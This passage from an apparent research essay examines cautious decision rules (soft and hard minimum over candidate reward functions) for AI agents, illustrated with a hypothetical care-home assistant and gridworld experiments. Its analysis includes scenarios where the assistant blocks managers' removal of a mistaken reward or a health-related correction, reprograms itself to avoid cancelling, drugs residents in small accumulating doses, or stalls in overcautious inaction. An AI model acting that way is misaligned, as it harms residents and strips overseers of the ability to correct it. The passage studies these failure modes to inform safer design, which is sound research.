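In the experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% of the mazes to have the cheese away from the corner before the mouse learned the right goal. The regret-based methods needed 1% or less. When regret was known exactly, the most flexible adversary succeeded in all three test environments, even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals. Exact regret is seldom available, though. In a harder environment with keys and chests, this adversary had to estimate regret from the agent's best result so far in each maze, and it did worse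 than ordinary training. The agent rarely opened many chests by luck, so the regret estimates were too low in exactly the mazes that mattered.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried the hard minimum, with an adversary that looked for the mazes where the mouse scored lowest. In most runs, about 80% of the mazes the adversary collected had walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese. The mouse scores zero in these mazes whatever it does, so it could learn nothing from them and did badly even in ordinary mazes. A candidate whose scores are always the lowest causes the same problem. Using regret avoids this because the regret in an impossible maze is zero.

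These results only partly carry over to uncertainty about a goal. The mouse can see which maze it is in, so one policy can have almost no regret in any of them. The care-home assistant can't see which candidate is right, and each of its options has a regret of at least 9 under some candidate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a version of their theorem for agents with incomplete information, but its guarantee is weaker by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid. They also assume that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes, whereas the assistant's rewards may be wrong in unusual situations.

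### Inertia in economics

Economists have studied a similar attachment to the status quo in people who don't know the odds. In 1986, Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* dropped the standard assumption that a person can compare any two options. His decision maker considers a range of probabilities and prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under all of them. If neither option meets this test, the two are not comparable. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the person stays with the status quo unless an alternative is better under all the probabilities.

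This is the unanimity condition with probabilities in place of candidates. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains that two options can each fail to beat the status quo while a mixture of them succeeds. In the care home, suppose a residents' council scores −0.2, −0.1 and 1, because the meetings are dull but give residents more say. The council and the schedule each fail the test alone, but together they score 1.8, 0.9 and 0.5, and pass. A designer can therefore reduce inaction by letting the assistant propose combinations of changes.

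Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, works in the opposite direction. He starts from people's tendency to keep what they have and derives a decision maker who leaves the status quo only for something better under every probability in a set. In one version of his model, having a status quo makes the person more cautious, because they use a larger set of probabilities when deciding whether to leave it than when choosing between other options. Ortoleva also describes an experiment in which people received a bet with unknown odds and could exchange it for one with known odds. They tended to keep the bet with unknown odds, although people usually avoid such bets when they start with neither. The assistant in the drugged care home likewise keeps a risk that it would never have taken on.

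Inertia also appears in financial markets. In the standard theory, an investor has exactly one price at which they want neither to buy an asset nor to sell it short (borrow it, sell it and buy it back later). Dow and Werlang's *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio* shows that an investor who dislikes unknown odds has a range of such prices.

*The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* (Chateauneuf and Ventura, 2009) repeats an example by Mukerji and Tallon. An asset will pay either 1 or 3, and an investor thinks the chance of 3 is between 40% and 70%, so the asset's expected value is between 1.8 and 2.4. The investor judges a purchase by the lower figure and a short sale by the higher one. At a price of 2, buying could lose 0.2 per unit on average and short selling could lose 0.4, so the investor does neither. The same is true at every price between 1.8 and 2.4.

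### Why small stakes are different

The no-trade range comes from a kink, or sudden change in slope, in the hard minimum at the point where the investor holds none of the asset. Let x be the size of a trade, positive for buying and negative for selling, and let m and M be the lowest and highest expected gains per unit. The hard minimum is xm for buying and xM for selling. If m is negative and M is positive, the hard minimum falls on both sides of x = 0, so even a very small trade lowers it.

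Any positive temperature removes the kink. If every candidate's score is proportional to x, the high-temperature approximation from earlier becomes a small-stakes approximation:

S(x) ≈ xμ − x²σ² / (2T)

The average gain from a trade of size x is xμ, while the penalty for disagreement depends on x², so the penalty shrinks much faster as the trade gets smaller. For small enough stakes, the agent follows the average. *Does Uncertainty Vanish in the Small?* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino, 2011) finds the same thing in the smooth ambiguity model, where a person's attitude to uncertainty about the odds has at most a second-order effect.

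Suppose an investor using a soft minimum gives equal weight to a 40% and a 70% chance that an asset pays $3 rather than $1. The investor trades at every price except the average expected value, $2.10. At a price of $2 and T = $10, the investor buys about 12 units. An investor who maximised the average would buy as many as possible, and one who used the hard minimum would buy none. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (2022) similarly reports that a hard minimum can rule out trading over a range of prices, while a trader with a smooth aversion to ambiguity generally trades, but in much smaller amounts than attitudes to risk alone would explain.

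The care-home assistant can also avoid inaction by acting on a smaller scale. At T = 0.1, the full schedule has a soft minimum of −0.39. If the home tries it on one day in ten, and this divides every score by ten, the soft minimum rises to 0.033, which beats doing nothing. The hard minimum would still be negative, at −0.05. At any positive temperature, every action with a positive average beats the baseline if it is scaled down enough.

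That includes the drugs, whose average is 2.67. At T = 1 the full dose has a soft minimum of −10.9, but 4% of it scores 0.4, 0.4 and −0.48, which gives a soft minimum of 0.015. An assistant with no better option would therefore give residents a small dose, and repeated small doses could add up to a large one. The argument also applies only to actions that can be scaled down with proportionally smaller effects, as when the home tries a schedule for a day. The bias towards the baseline remains for large actions that can't be divided, such as a hip replacement.

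### Inaction, an unchanged world and customary behaviour

"Keeping the status quo" can mean taking no action, keeping the world as it is or carrying on with the usual behaviour. Research on side effects uses different baselines for these. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues explain that an agent can compare the results of its actions with the initial state, with what would have happened if it had never acted, or with what would happen if it did nothing at the next step. Using the training features as the baseline, as the Lavaland robot did, comes closest to the usual behaviour.

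The first two are the same in a world that never changes by itself, but they differ in a real care home. Suppose winter arrives, and the rooms get cold if the assistant does nothing. It can turn on the heating, but then it has to lock the windows, which residents like to open.

| Baseline | Option | A | B | C | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking no action | Leave the heating off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
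| Taking no action | Turn it on | 5 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The warm rooms of autumn | Leave the heating off | −5 | −4 | −1 | −5 |
| The warm rooms of autumn | Turn it on | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

If the baseline is inaction, an assistant using the hard minimum lets the residents get cold. If the baseline is the state of the home in autumn, the assistant turns on the heating. If the baseline is customary behaviour, the decision depends on when the assistant was trained. An assistant trained in winter would treat heated rooms as normal and keep the heating on, while one trained in summer would leave it off.

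With the autumn baseline, the assistant tries to undo changes it didn't cause, including good ones. There is also no longer a guarantee that some option scores zero. Once the world has changed, every option may be worse than the baseline under some candidate, and the assistant may take drastic action to raise whichever candidate's score is furthest below zero.

### When is favouring the status quo a mistake?

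A preference for the status quo can be rational. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) reserve the term "status quo bias" for an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one of which had a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose between six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with the reliable supply chose to keep it, and 58% of the others chose to keep their cheaper, less reliable service. Under 6% of each group chose the service that the other group had.

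Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad and that decreasing it would be bad too, they have to explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. Few of the possible amounts can be better than those on either side, so it is reasonable to suspect bias if they have no good explanation.

The care-home assistant fails the test at T = 0.3. It rejects the schedule, which adds activities at the expense of some control, and it would also reject an equal change in the opposite direction. The candidates do not explain why it rejects both, since A and B favour more activities and C favours fewer, and the present amount is not best under any of them. Above about T = 0.48, the assistant accepts the schedule and passes.

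One answer to the test is that change can be expensive, as it would be for the United States to adopt metric units. A designer should include that cost in the candidates' scores, where the assistant can weigh it against the benefits, instead of relying on the baseline to discourage all change equally. Another answer is that change can be risky, but Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty favours the present only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains, since surprises can also be good. A soft minimum is designed to depart from this principle, because it can reject a change with a positive average. This makes sense if large losses are worse than the scores indicate, but it is hard to defend for a loss of half a point.

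Bostrom and Ord's second test distinguishes doing nothing from keeping the world unchanged. In their example, a chemical in the water is about to cause mild brain damage, and a safe, permanent treatment would raise people's intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would approve of the treatment. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they ever were unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add poison to the water to prevent this. That implies the higher intelligence is good, and that people had a reason to want the treatment even without the chemical.

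In a similar example, the assistant errs at T = 0.3 whichever baseline it uses. Suppose a staff shortage is about to reduce activities, and the new schedule would make up for it exactly. If the baseline is inaction, the assistant rejects the schedule and lets activities fall. If the baseline is the original state of the home, it introduces the schedule, but cancels it when the staff return because activities would otherwise rise above their original level. At T = 1, the assistant introduces the schedule and keeps it with either baseline.

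The best reason to favour the present is evidence that people can live with it. Giving the present a score of zero under every candidate hides the difference between a candidate under which it is acceptable and one under which it is a disaster. That does little harm if the disaster is unlikely. A home where residents have been able to complain, change the routine or leave for many years is probably tolerable under whichever candidate is right, even if it is not the best possible. An untested plan has no such record, and it may be terrible in a way that none of the training examples reveals. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar argument about biology. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because evolution would have selected against one that wasn't. They add that this holds only if conditions haven't changed and the process was selecting for what people now value.

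The evidence also has to be independent of what it is used to judge. In the drugged home, residents smile and say they are happy, but the drugs would make them do so however bad their situation was. If the designer sets the baseline to the home before the drugs, continuing the drugs has a soft minimum of −10.9 at T = 1 and stopping them scores zero, so the assistant stops.

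## What happens over many decisions?

A temperature that works well for one decision can be wrong for a series of them. Its effect depends on whether the agent takes the soft minimum separately for each action, or only once, after adding up each candidate reward function's scores over the whole plan.

### Why a long plan is like a low temperature

Suppose an agent repeats an action N times and the scores simply add up, so that candidate i gives the whole plan N u_i. If S_T(u) is the soft minimum of an action with scores u at temperature T, then

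S_T(N u) = −T log( Σ p_i exp(−N u_i / T) )

= N × [ −(T/N) log( Σ p_i exp(−u_i / (T/N)) ) ]

= N × S_{T/N}(u)

The plan's score at temperature T is N times the score of a single action at temperature T/N. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) proves the same identity for any positive multiple of an uncertain reward. Lowering the temperature never raises a soft minimum, so a longer plan never scores better per action than a shorter one and usually scores worse.

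Suppose the care home assistant could make twenty changes like the new activity schedule, one a month, each setting a little more of the day in advance. Each change scores 2 under reported happiness (A), 1 under smiling (B) and −0.5 under control over the day (C). The table uses T = 1, and doing nothing scores zero.

| Changes | A | B | C | Separate scores added up | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
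| 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.00 | −0.41 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | −10 | 6.64 | −8.90 |

An assistant that scores each change separately makes all twenty. By the end, residents have lost 10 points of control, almost as much as they would have lost with the mood drugs. Each loss of 0.5 is below C's veto threshold of 1.1, but the total is about nine times that threshold. An assistant that scores whole plans would make only one change.

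Small doses of the mood drugs add up in the same way. The 4% dose that passes at T = 1 amounts to a full dose after 25 repetitions.

If C is what people want in January, it is still what they want in February, so the losses under C accumulate. Separate scoring would be correct if the right candidate were instead drawn independently each month, because the soft minimum of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their soft minima. The twenty changes would then score 6.64.

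A hard minimum doesn't have this problem. Each candidate's total is at least the sum of the lowest scores at each step:

min_i Σ_t u_i(a_t) ≥ Σ_t min_i u_i(a_t)

If every step passes on its own, the whole plan passes too. Scoring each step separately can therefore make a hard minimum stricter, as it did for the robot in Lavaland, but never more lenient.

With a soft minimum it can go either way. Let v_i and w_i be the values of exp(−u_i/T) for two steps, which are large when candidate i gives the step a low score. The whole plan scores worse than the two steps added together exactly when

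Σ p_i v_i w_i > (Σ p_i v_i)(Σ p_i w_i)

This happens when the losses tend to fall on the same candidates. If they fall on different candidates, the plan can score better than its parts. At T = 0.3, the residents' council (−0.2, −0.1 and 1) has a soft minimum of −0.04 and the schedule has one of −0.17, but together they score 0.76.

Scoring whole plans fixes accumulating harm but makes the agent more cautious the longer it plans. An action that loses anything under some candidate fails if the agent repeats it often enough. A single change breaks even at a temperature of 0.48, so a designer who wants to allow twenty changes needs a temperature of about 10 for the whole plan, since 10/20 is just above 0.48.

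### Plans the agent won't finish

An agent can also choose a good plan and abandon it halfway, which economists call dynamic inconsistency. At T = 0.3, the assistant plans to set up the council in January and introduce the schedule in February. In February it measures from the new status quo, scores the schedule alone at −0.17, and stops. The home then has only the council, an outcome the assistant would have rejected in January.

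The assistant can avoid this particular failure by keeping a running total for each candidate. If candidate i has already gained g_i, this total multiplies its weight by exp(−g_i/T), so candidates that have gained a lot have less influence over the next decision. The council gave C a point, which makes a later loss of half a point under C easier to accept. The same totals would stop an assistant that had started on the twenty monthly changes, because past losses under C make each further loss harder to accept.

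New information causes a different kind of inconsistency. Suppose the assistant can book an outing, and the driver will toss a coin to choose between the beach and a museum. Two equally weighted candidates disagree about the destinations:

| | Beach | Museum | Before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Second candidate | −3 | 5 | 1 |

If each candidate scores a gamble by its average, the outing scores 1 under both, and the assistant books it at any temperature. Once the assistant learns the destination, the outing scores 5 under one candidate and −3 under the other. At T = 1 the soft minimum is −2.3, so the assistant cancels, whichever destination it learns. It also cancels at any other temperature below about 7.7. If the assistant foresees this, it has a reason to commit itself in advance, for instance by buying tickets it can't return or reprogramming itself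 so that it can't cancel.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, give an example that involves no disagreement about goals. An agent has to predict whether Y is 0 or 1 and knows only that Y is 1 with probability two thirds. It will first see another number, X, which could be related to Y in any way. Before seeing X, the plan with the best worst case is to ignore X and predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. After seeing X, whatever its value, the agent can no longer rule out any probability for Y, so the plan with the best worst case is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time.

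They explain the reversal as a change of adversary. Before the observation, the agent prepares for an adversary who must choose the probabilities without knowing X, and afterwards for one who can choose them based on X.

### What consistency costs

One way to restore consistency is to plan for the stronger adversary from the start. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) does this for agents that know their reward but are unsure how likely each outcome of their actions is. The method relies on rectangularity, a condition that the economists Epstein and Schneider had introduced. It requires that the adversary's choice at one step never limits its later choices. The agent can then work backwards from the last step, choosing at each step the action whose worst case, counting everything that follows, is best.

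Grünwald and Halpern prove that under this condition, any plan that is minimax-optimal after an observation was also minimax-optimal before it. The converse also holds if every probability distribution in the set gives every observation a positive probability. Their proofs assume finite sets of observations, outcomes and actions.

To make the candidates for the outing rectangular, a designer has to add every combination of their scores for the two destinations. One of the added candidates scores both destinations at −3, so a hard minimum rejects the outing before the coin toss as well as after. The assistant is now consistent, but a candidate that nobody had proposed makes it miss an outing that both original candidates favoured. Making three candidates rectangular over twenty separate decisions produces up to 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion.

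Iyengar shows how strange the added possibilities can be with a version of Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Rectangularity lets the adversary use one mixture for the announcement and another for the final colour. If the unknown balls are all green for the announcement and all blue for the final colour, the probability of red is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, although a third of the balls are red.

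Researchers accept this partly because it makes the calculation manageable. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) shows that working backwards in this way takes almost no more computing than ordinary planning. Their shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, compares an adversary who fixes the probabilities once with one who can change them at every step. The second adversary is easier to plan against, and its worst case is never better for the agent. If the agent discounts future costs, the difference between the two worst cases shrinks towards zero as the plan gets longer. The agent would still reject the outing, because their method treats the uncertainty in each situation separately, and the outing is attractive only because the candidates' opinions about the two destinations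 are linked.

Grand-Clément (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that for uncertain outcomes in general, only rectangular sets allow this kind of backward planning. Uncertain rewards are easier to handle because a plan's expected total is proportional to the rewards. If an agent knows how its actions affect the world and has a finite list of candidate reward functions, it can find the best whole plan by linear programming, a standard, efficient method, without making the list rectangular. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, found that keeping the rewards linked in this way made behaviour less conservative in their experiments.

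The agent may still want to change such a plan later. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two situations. An agent that knows it is in the second should take a safe action. If it is equally likely to start in either, its best plan for the second is to toss a coin between the safe action and a riskier one, because the riskier one does best under the rewards that make the first situation worst. Once the agent finds itself in the second situation, it no longer needs that hedge and would do better to take the safe action.

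The agent can also be consistent by applying one soft minimum to both chance and the candidates, instead of averaging over chance. Hau and colleagues show that taking the soft minimum in stages, as information arrives, then gives the same result as taking it all at once. If the agent keeps running totals and its temperature and baseline stay fixed, it never has a reason to abandon its plan. But the outing now scores −2.3 before the coin toss too, so the residents again miss their outing.

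Hau and colleagues' planning method assumes that the uncertain model of the world is redrawn at every step. If the candidates were also redrawn at every step, separate scoring would return, along with all twenty schedule changes.

The temperature also has to stay the same. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) proves consistency for the corresponding measure in finance when its risk parameter is constant. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) shows that discounting can break consistency even at a constant temperature. If the assistant discounts by 20% a year and T = 0.4, a schedule starting next year scores 1.6, 0.8 and −0.4, for a soft minimum of 0.02, and the assistant agrees to it. A year later the scores are no longer discounted, the soft minimum is −0.07, and the assistant refuses. Hau and colleagues propose raising the temperature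 over time to offset the discount, so that it would be 0.5 in the second year.

### When is evidence worth having?

If the agent could find out which candidate is right, it would need less caution. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions: the agent's choices must not affect the facts it is uncertain about, it must be dynamically consistent, and its probabilities must be well behaved. The theorem can also fail if other people react to the fact that the agent has learned something.

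An agent that applies one soft minimum to everything meets the consistency condition, because it maximises the average of −exp(−u/T), where u is its total score. It will therefore accept free evidence, but may not give up many points to get it. Suppose the care-home assistant could learn for certain which of A, B and C is right. It would use the drugs if A or B were right and make the token gesture if C were. An assistant that maximises the average would give up as many as 4.0 points to learn this, while one using a soft minimum at T = 1 would give up at most 0.87. The evidence is worth nothing under a hard minimum, because the worst case is 0.1 with or without it.

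A cautious agent may gain nothing from weak evidence, even about something that matters a lot. In the earlier example of a resident's brother asking to visit, the right decision scores 5 and the wrong one −5, and a note points to the right one 80% of the time. With one soft minimum over everything, the assistant acts on the note only at temperatures above about 3.6. At T = 1, the note would have to be right more than 99.3% of the time for the assistant to act on it.

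The assistant that averages over chance has the opposite problem with the outing. If it knows that it will cancel once it hears the destination, it would give up as much as one point to avoid hearing it. This problem comes from learning a fact that the candidates score differently, and evidence purely about which candidate is right can't cause it.

*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires under the plausible decision theories available for them. It favours theories that permit such an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require the agent to avoid it. There are exceptions. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves that for one class of uncertainty, in which data can narrow down the answer without settling it, an agent that minimises its worst expected loss still places a higher value on more informative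 experiments.

Experimenting helps only if the agent can see the results. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. One candidate gives a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other candidate does the reverse. If the agent can't see its rewards, it can do no better than toss a coin each time. When each reward counts 90% as much as the one before, this gives an expected total of 5. If the agent sees its first reward, it knows which action to take from then on, and the expected total rises to 9.5.

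Adding a third candidate that gives a reward of 0.5 for either action removes this benefit under a hard minimum. If that candidate is right, learning makes no difference, so the worst case is 5 with or without it. With equal weights and T = 1, the soft minimum for the plan to learn is still 6.1.

### Would the agent protect a mistaken candidate?

People may realise that a candidate is wrong and want to remove it. One objection to the minimax proposal is that the AI could foresee this and try to prevent its removal, because the mistaken candidate gives a low score to a future in which it has no influence.

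Suppose the managers plan to remove candidate D, which rewards quiet corridors. Compared with keeping D, removing it would score 4, 3 and 2 under A, B and C, because livelier activities could go ahead, and −6 under D. If the baseline is what happens when the assistant does nothing, it already includes the removal, so blocking the removal scores −4, −3, −2 and 6. With equal weights, the soft minimum of these scores is −3.0 at T = 1 and negative at every temperature. At temperatures below about 10.5, the assistant would not block the removal however high blocking scored under D.

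The result reverses if the baseline is the present arrangement, with D still on the list. Blocking the removal scores zero, while allowing it has a soft minimum of −4.6, so the assistant blocks it. Cutting D's weight to 1% raises the score for allowing it to −1.4, which is still below zero.

The assistant might instead treat the managers' decision as evidence. Suppose they would remove D 95% of the time if it were wrong, but only 5% of the time if it were right. Each candidate's score assumes that the candidate is right, so the expected loss under D falls from 6 to 0.3. Even measured from the present arrangement, a policy of letting the managers decide has a soft minimum of 0.93, so the assistant accepts it. An assistant using a hard minimum still rejects it because of the expected loss of 0.3. An assistant that applies one soft minimum to everything, including the managers' possible mistakes,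 also rejects the policy, because it scores −1.7. This rule keeps the assistant faithful to its plans, but it can also make the assistant resist correction.

A baseline that includes the correction protects people only if the correction raises the score under some candidate on the list. Suppose the assistant has been cancelling hospital appointments, which scores 3 under A, B and C because none of them measures health. The managers notice and plan to restore the appointments by adding a candidate that measures health. Blocking this correction scores 3 under all three existing candidates, so the assistant would try to block it at every temperature and under a hard minimum.

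## What do experiments show about caution and usefulness?

When a reward is flawed, some caution usually gives better results than none, but very cautious agents can get stuck or pass up large benefits. Most of the experiments test methods related to the soft minimum. The closest is the study by Smith and colleagues, which includes an agent that in effect follows a soft minimum at T = 1.

### Bottles, boxes and doors

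Smith and colleagues trained agents in four gridworlds taken from earlier work by Peter Vamplew and colleagues. A gridworld is a small grid of squares that an agent crosses one step at a time. Each agent receives a main score, which rises when it finishes the task and drops by a point per step, and an impact score, which drops by a point for a side effect.

In Breakable Bottles, the agent delivers two bottles to the end of a corridor for 25 points each. It can carry both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on a square along the way, and a dropped bottle breaks. Unbreakable Bottles is the same except that the agent can pick the bottle up again. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it stays stuck, or push it left, which takes more steps but is reversible. In Doors, the agent needs six moves if it leaves the doors open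 behind it, eight if it closes them, and ten if it avoids them by taking a corridor.

The researchers judged the agents by a third score that the agents did not receive. This was the main score minus 50 for each bottle left on the floor, 25 for each wall the box ended up touching, or 10 for each open door. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes under each rule for combining the two scores the agents received, then ran another 100 episodes without learning. They repeated every experiment 100 times.

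The simplest rule, the linear sum, adds the two scores. Of the two transforms described earlier, exponential loss aversion (ELA) replaces each score x with 1 − exp(−x) before adding, while SFELLA does this only for losses and replaces a gain with log(x + 1). LELA adds x to ELA's formula so that larger gains keep raising the total, and SEBA squares the losses on the impact score and leaves the main score unchanged. The researchers compared these rules with Vamplew's thresholded rule, under which an agent first brings its impact score up to a set level and only then tries to raise its main score.

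A short calculation shows why ELA ranks outcomes exactly as a soft minimum does at T = 1. With n equally weighted objectives and scores x_i, that soft minimum is

S = −log( (1/n) Σ exp(−x_i) )

so Σ exp(−x_i) = n exp(−S). ELA's total is therefore

Σ (1 − exp(−x_i)) = n − Σ exp(−x_i) = n (1 − exp(−S))

which rises whenever S rises. An earlier workshop paper by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, includes a factor c that multiplies each score before the transform. Using the same c for every objective gives a soft minimum at T = 1/c. They left c at 1 and suggested changing it in future work.

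The agents apply these rules to each action's expected scores, so they average over chance before applying any caution. In these four gridworlds, they also keep no running totals of past gains and losses. An agent of this kind can abandon a plan halfway, as the care-home assistant did when it cancelled the outing.

### Scores during learning

The table gives the mean hidden score over the training episodes.

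| Gridworld | ELA | Linear sum | SFELLA | Thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 4.08 | 1.48 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| Doors | −9.33 | −0.47 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
| Sokoban | 5.28 | −14.97 | −10.29 | 10.76 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 16.35 | 28.76 | 27.99 | 27.09 |

ELA beat the linear sum in Breakable Bottles and Sokoban, where damage can be permanent, and lost to it in Doors and Unbreakable Bottles, where the agent can undo its mistakes. This makes sense, because caution prevents little harm when the agent can pick up a dropped bottle in a few steps, but four gridworlds are too few to establish a pattern.

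ELA's poor score in Doors is probably due largely to scale. The desired route earns 43 points on the main score, and the long corridor earns 41. After ELA's transform, the two scores differ by about 10⁻¹⁸, which is less than the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. The agent therefore has no usable incentive to hurry until it has wasted dozens of steps. Smith and colleagues designed their functions for scores mostly between −3 and 3. A temperature of about 17 would bring a main score of 50 into that range, but then an impact of −1 would have little effect. The two objectives need comparable scales before a single temperature can suit both.

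These figures include the early episodes, when the agents had learned little and often acted at random. They are a fair measure of an agent that has to learn while in use, when its mistakes do real damage, but a poor guide to how it will behave once trained. In Breakable Bottles, SFELLA scored more than three times as much as the thresholded rule during learning, yet both scored 36 afterwards. The published scores after training leave out ELA, so its −9.33 in Doors could reflect slow learning, a bad final policy or both.

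### Changing the scale of one objective

The researchers also repeated the experiment with one of the two scores multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. This changes how much a point of that score is worth compared with a point of the other. They did not rescale both scores together, which they would have had to do to change the temperature.

One of these tests turned the linear sum into one of the best rules in the study. The table gives hidden scores after training.

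| Gridworld | Linear sum | Linear sum, impact × 100 | SFELLA | Thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Doors | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −4.00 | 40.00 | 4.36 | 40.00 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 43.70 | 43.62 | 43.64 | 43.63 |

When the researchers multiplied the impact score by 100, adding the scores matched or nearly matched the best result in every gridworld. This fits Armstrong's argument that a designer can build caution into the scores and then average them. But the designer has to get the size of the adjustment right. When the researchers multiplied the impact score by only 10, the agent using the linear sum still pushed the box into the corner and scored −4.

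SFELLA's results stayed at 36 in Breakable Bottles and 43 in Doors when the researchers varied the scale of the main score ten-thousandfold, while the linear sum's fell as low as 16 and 25. SFELLA was more fragile when they rescaled the impact score. At a hundredth of the original scale, it scored 7.01 in Breakable Bottles, compared with the linear sum's 26.38.

Like a temperature, the threshold in the thresholded rule works only at the scale it was chosen for, because it is in units of the impact score. Shrinking that score by a factor of 100 cut the rule's results from 43 to 25 in Doors and from 40 to −4 in Sokoban.

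### The agent that could not put a bottle down

The thresholded agent's caution could also lead to inaction. While exploring in Breakable Bottles, it sometimes picked up both bottles. It couldn't put one down, and walking to the destination risked a breakage that would take its impact score below the threshold. Under the thresholded rule, the main score counts only once the impact score is safe from falling below the threshold, so the points the agent lost by waiting didn't affect its choice, and it stopped doing anything useful. Vamplew and colleagues had reported this kind of stalling in 2021.

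In some of Smith and colleagues' repetitions, the thresholded agent's main score stopped improving at around episode 2,000 and did not catch up with SFELLA's until around episode 4,000. By then the agent was exploring less and no longer got into that position.

With either a soft or a hard minimum, the agent would eventually stop waiting. Each step spent waiting loses a point on the main score, and after enough steps that loss is worse than a broken bottle. The care-home assistant has no such incentive to act, because every candidate gives doing nothing a score of zero.

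In the workshop paper, Smith and colleagues expected an agent with dozens of objectives to choose inaction most of the time, and hoped that a soft minimum would let it act more without much more risk. Their experiments used only two or three objectives, so this remains untested.

Continuous rules also help during learning because they give the agent feedback on small improvements. To check this, the researchers rounded the scores that SFELLA received. Rounding the impact score to the nearest 100 lowered SFELLA's result in Breakable Bottles from about 6.6 to 1.4, close to the linear sum's result. Rounding the main score to the nearest 100 lowered SFELLA's result to −40, because the agent then got little feedback on its progress.

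### An agent that ignored gold

A second set of experiments tested whether cautious agents respond to large gains. In a task designed by Matthias Rolf, an agent moves between a food tile and a drink tile, and collecting one uses up the other. An agent that maximises the plain sum settles on a single resource. Rolf's rule, MORE, replaces each total x with −exp(−x), which differs from ELA only by a constant. Smith and colleagues confirmed that the two behave identically. Agents using MORE or SFELLA alternated between the tiles and kept both resources in balance.

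The researchers then added a gold tile. Visiting it uses up food and drink, but the agent never loses the gold it has collected. When a visit earned 0.1 gold, neither agent went there often. The researchers repeatedly doubled the reward until it reached 1.6, where SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold and MORE spent 40. MORE's visits had peaked when the tile was worth between 0.2 and 0.4, then declined as the reward grew. Gains level off under MORE's rule, so after a few high-reward visits, more gold added little value.

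SFELLA collected gold at the expense of a small deficit in food and drink, averaging about 2 points per 1,000 steps. If people want gold, MORE forgoes a large benefit for very little extra security. But MORE's indifference to gold is useful if gold is a mistaken candidate, like the videos of happy people in Armstrong's example, because it stops the mistake from dominating.

### How often does a proxy fail?

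The gridworld designers wanted agents to finish tasks and do little damage. An agent choosing between rival interpretations of a goal also has to deal with wrong rewards, so the value of caution depends partly on how often optimising a wrong reward does harm.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) estimated how often the Goodhart effect occurs, meaning that the true reward rises at first and later falls as a proxy is optimised more strongly. They used small simulated environments, including gridworlds, cliffs and randomly generated worlds. They drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the truth, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. Then they optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The Goodhart effect occurred in 19.3% of experiments. In the rest, the strongest optimisation they tried did at least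 as well as anything weaker, so an agent would have gained nothing by holding back.

The drop was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward. We can't infer much about real systems from the exact percentage, because neither people's goals nor designers' mistakes are random. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a method that maximises the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain, but they tested early stopping instead.

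### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues ran a more realistic test with language models. They trained five reward models on the same data, used them as an ensemble to score the same answers, and compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the hard minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

The researchers used a much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges because having people judge every answer would have been too expensive. They treated its scores as the truth and trained the smaller models on its preferences. In some runs they reversed 25% of those preferences, since human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

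The experiments used two methods of optimisation. In the first, best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers (up to 12,500 here) and returns the one with the highest score. The second, reinforcement learning, changes the model itself so that its answers score higher.

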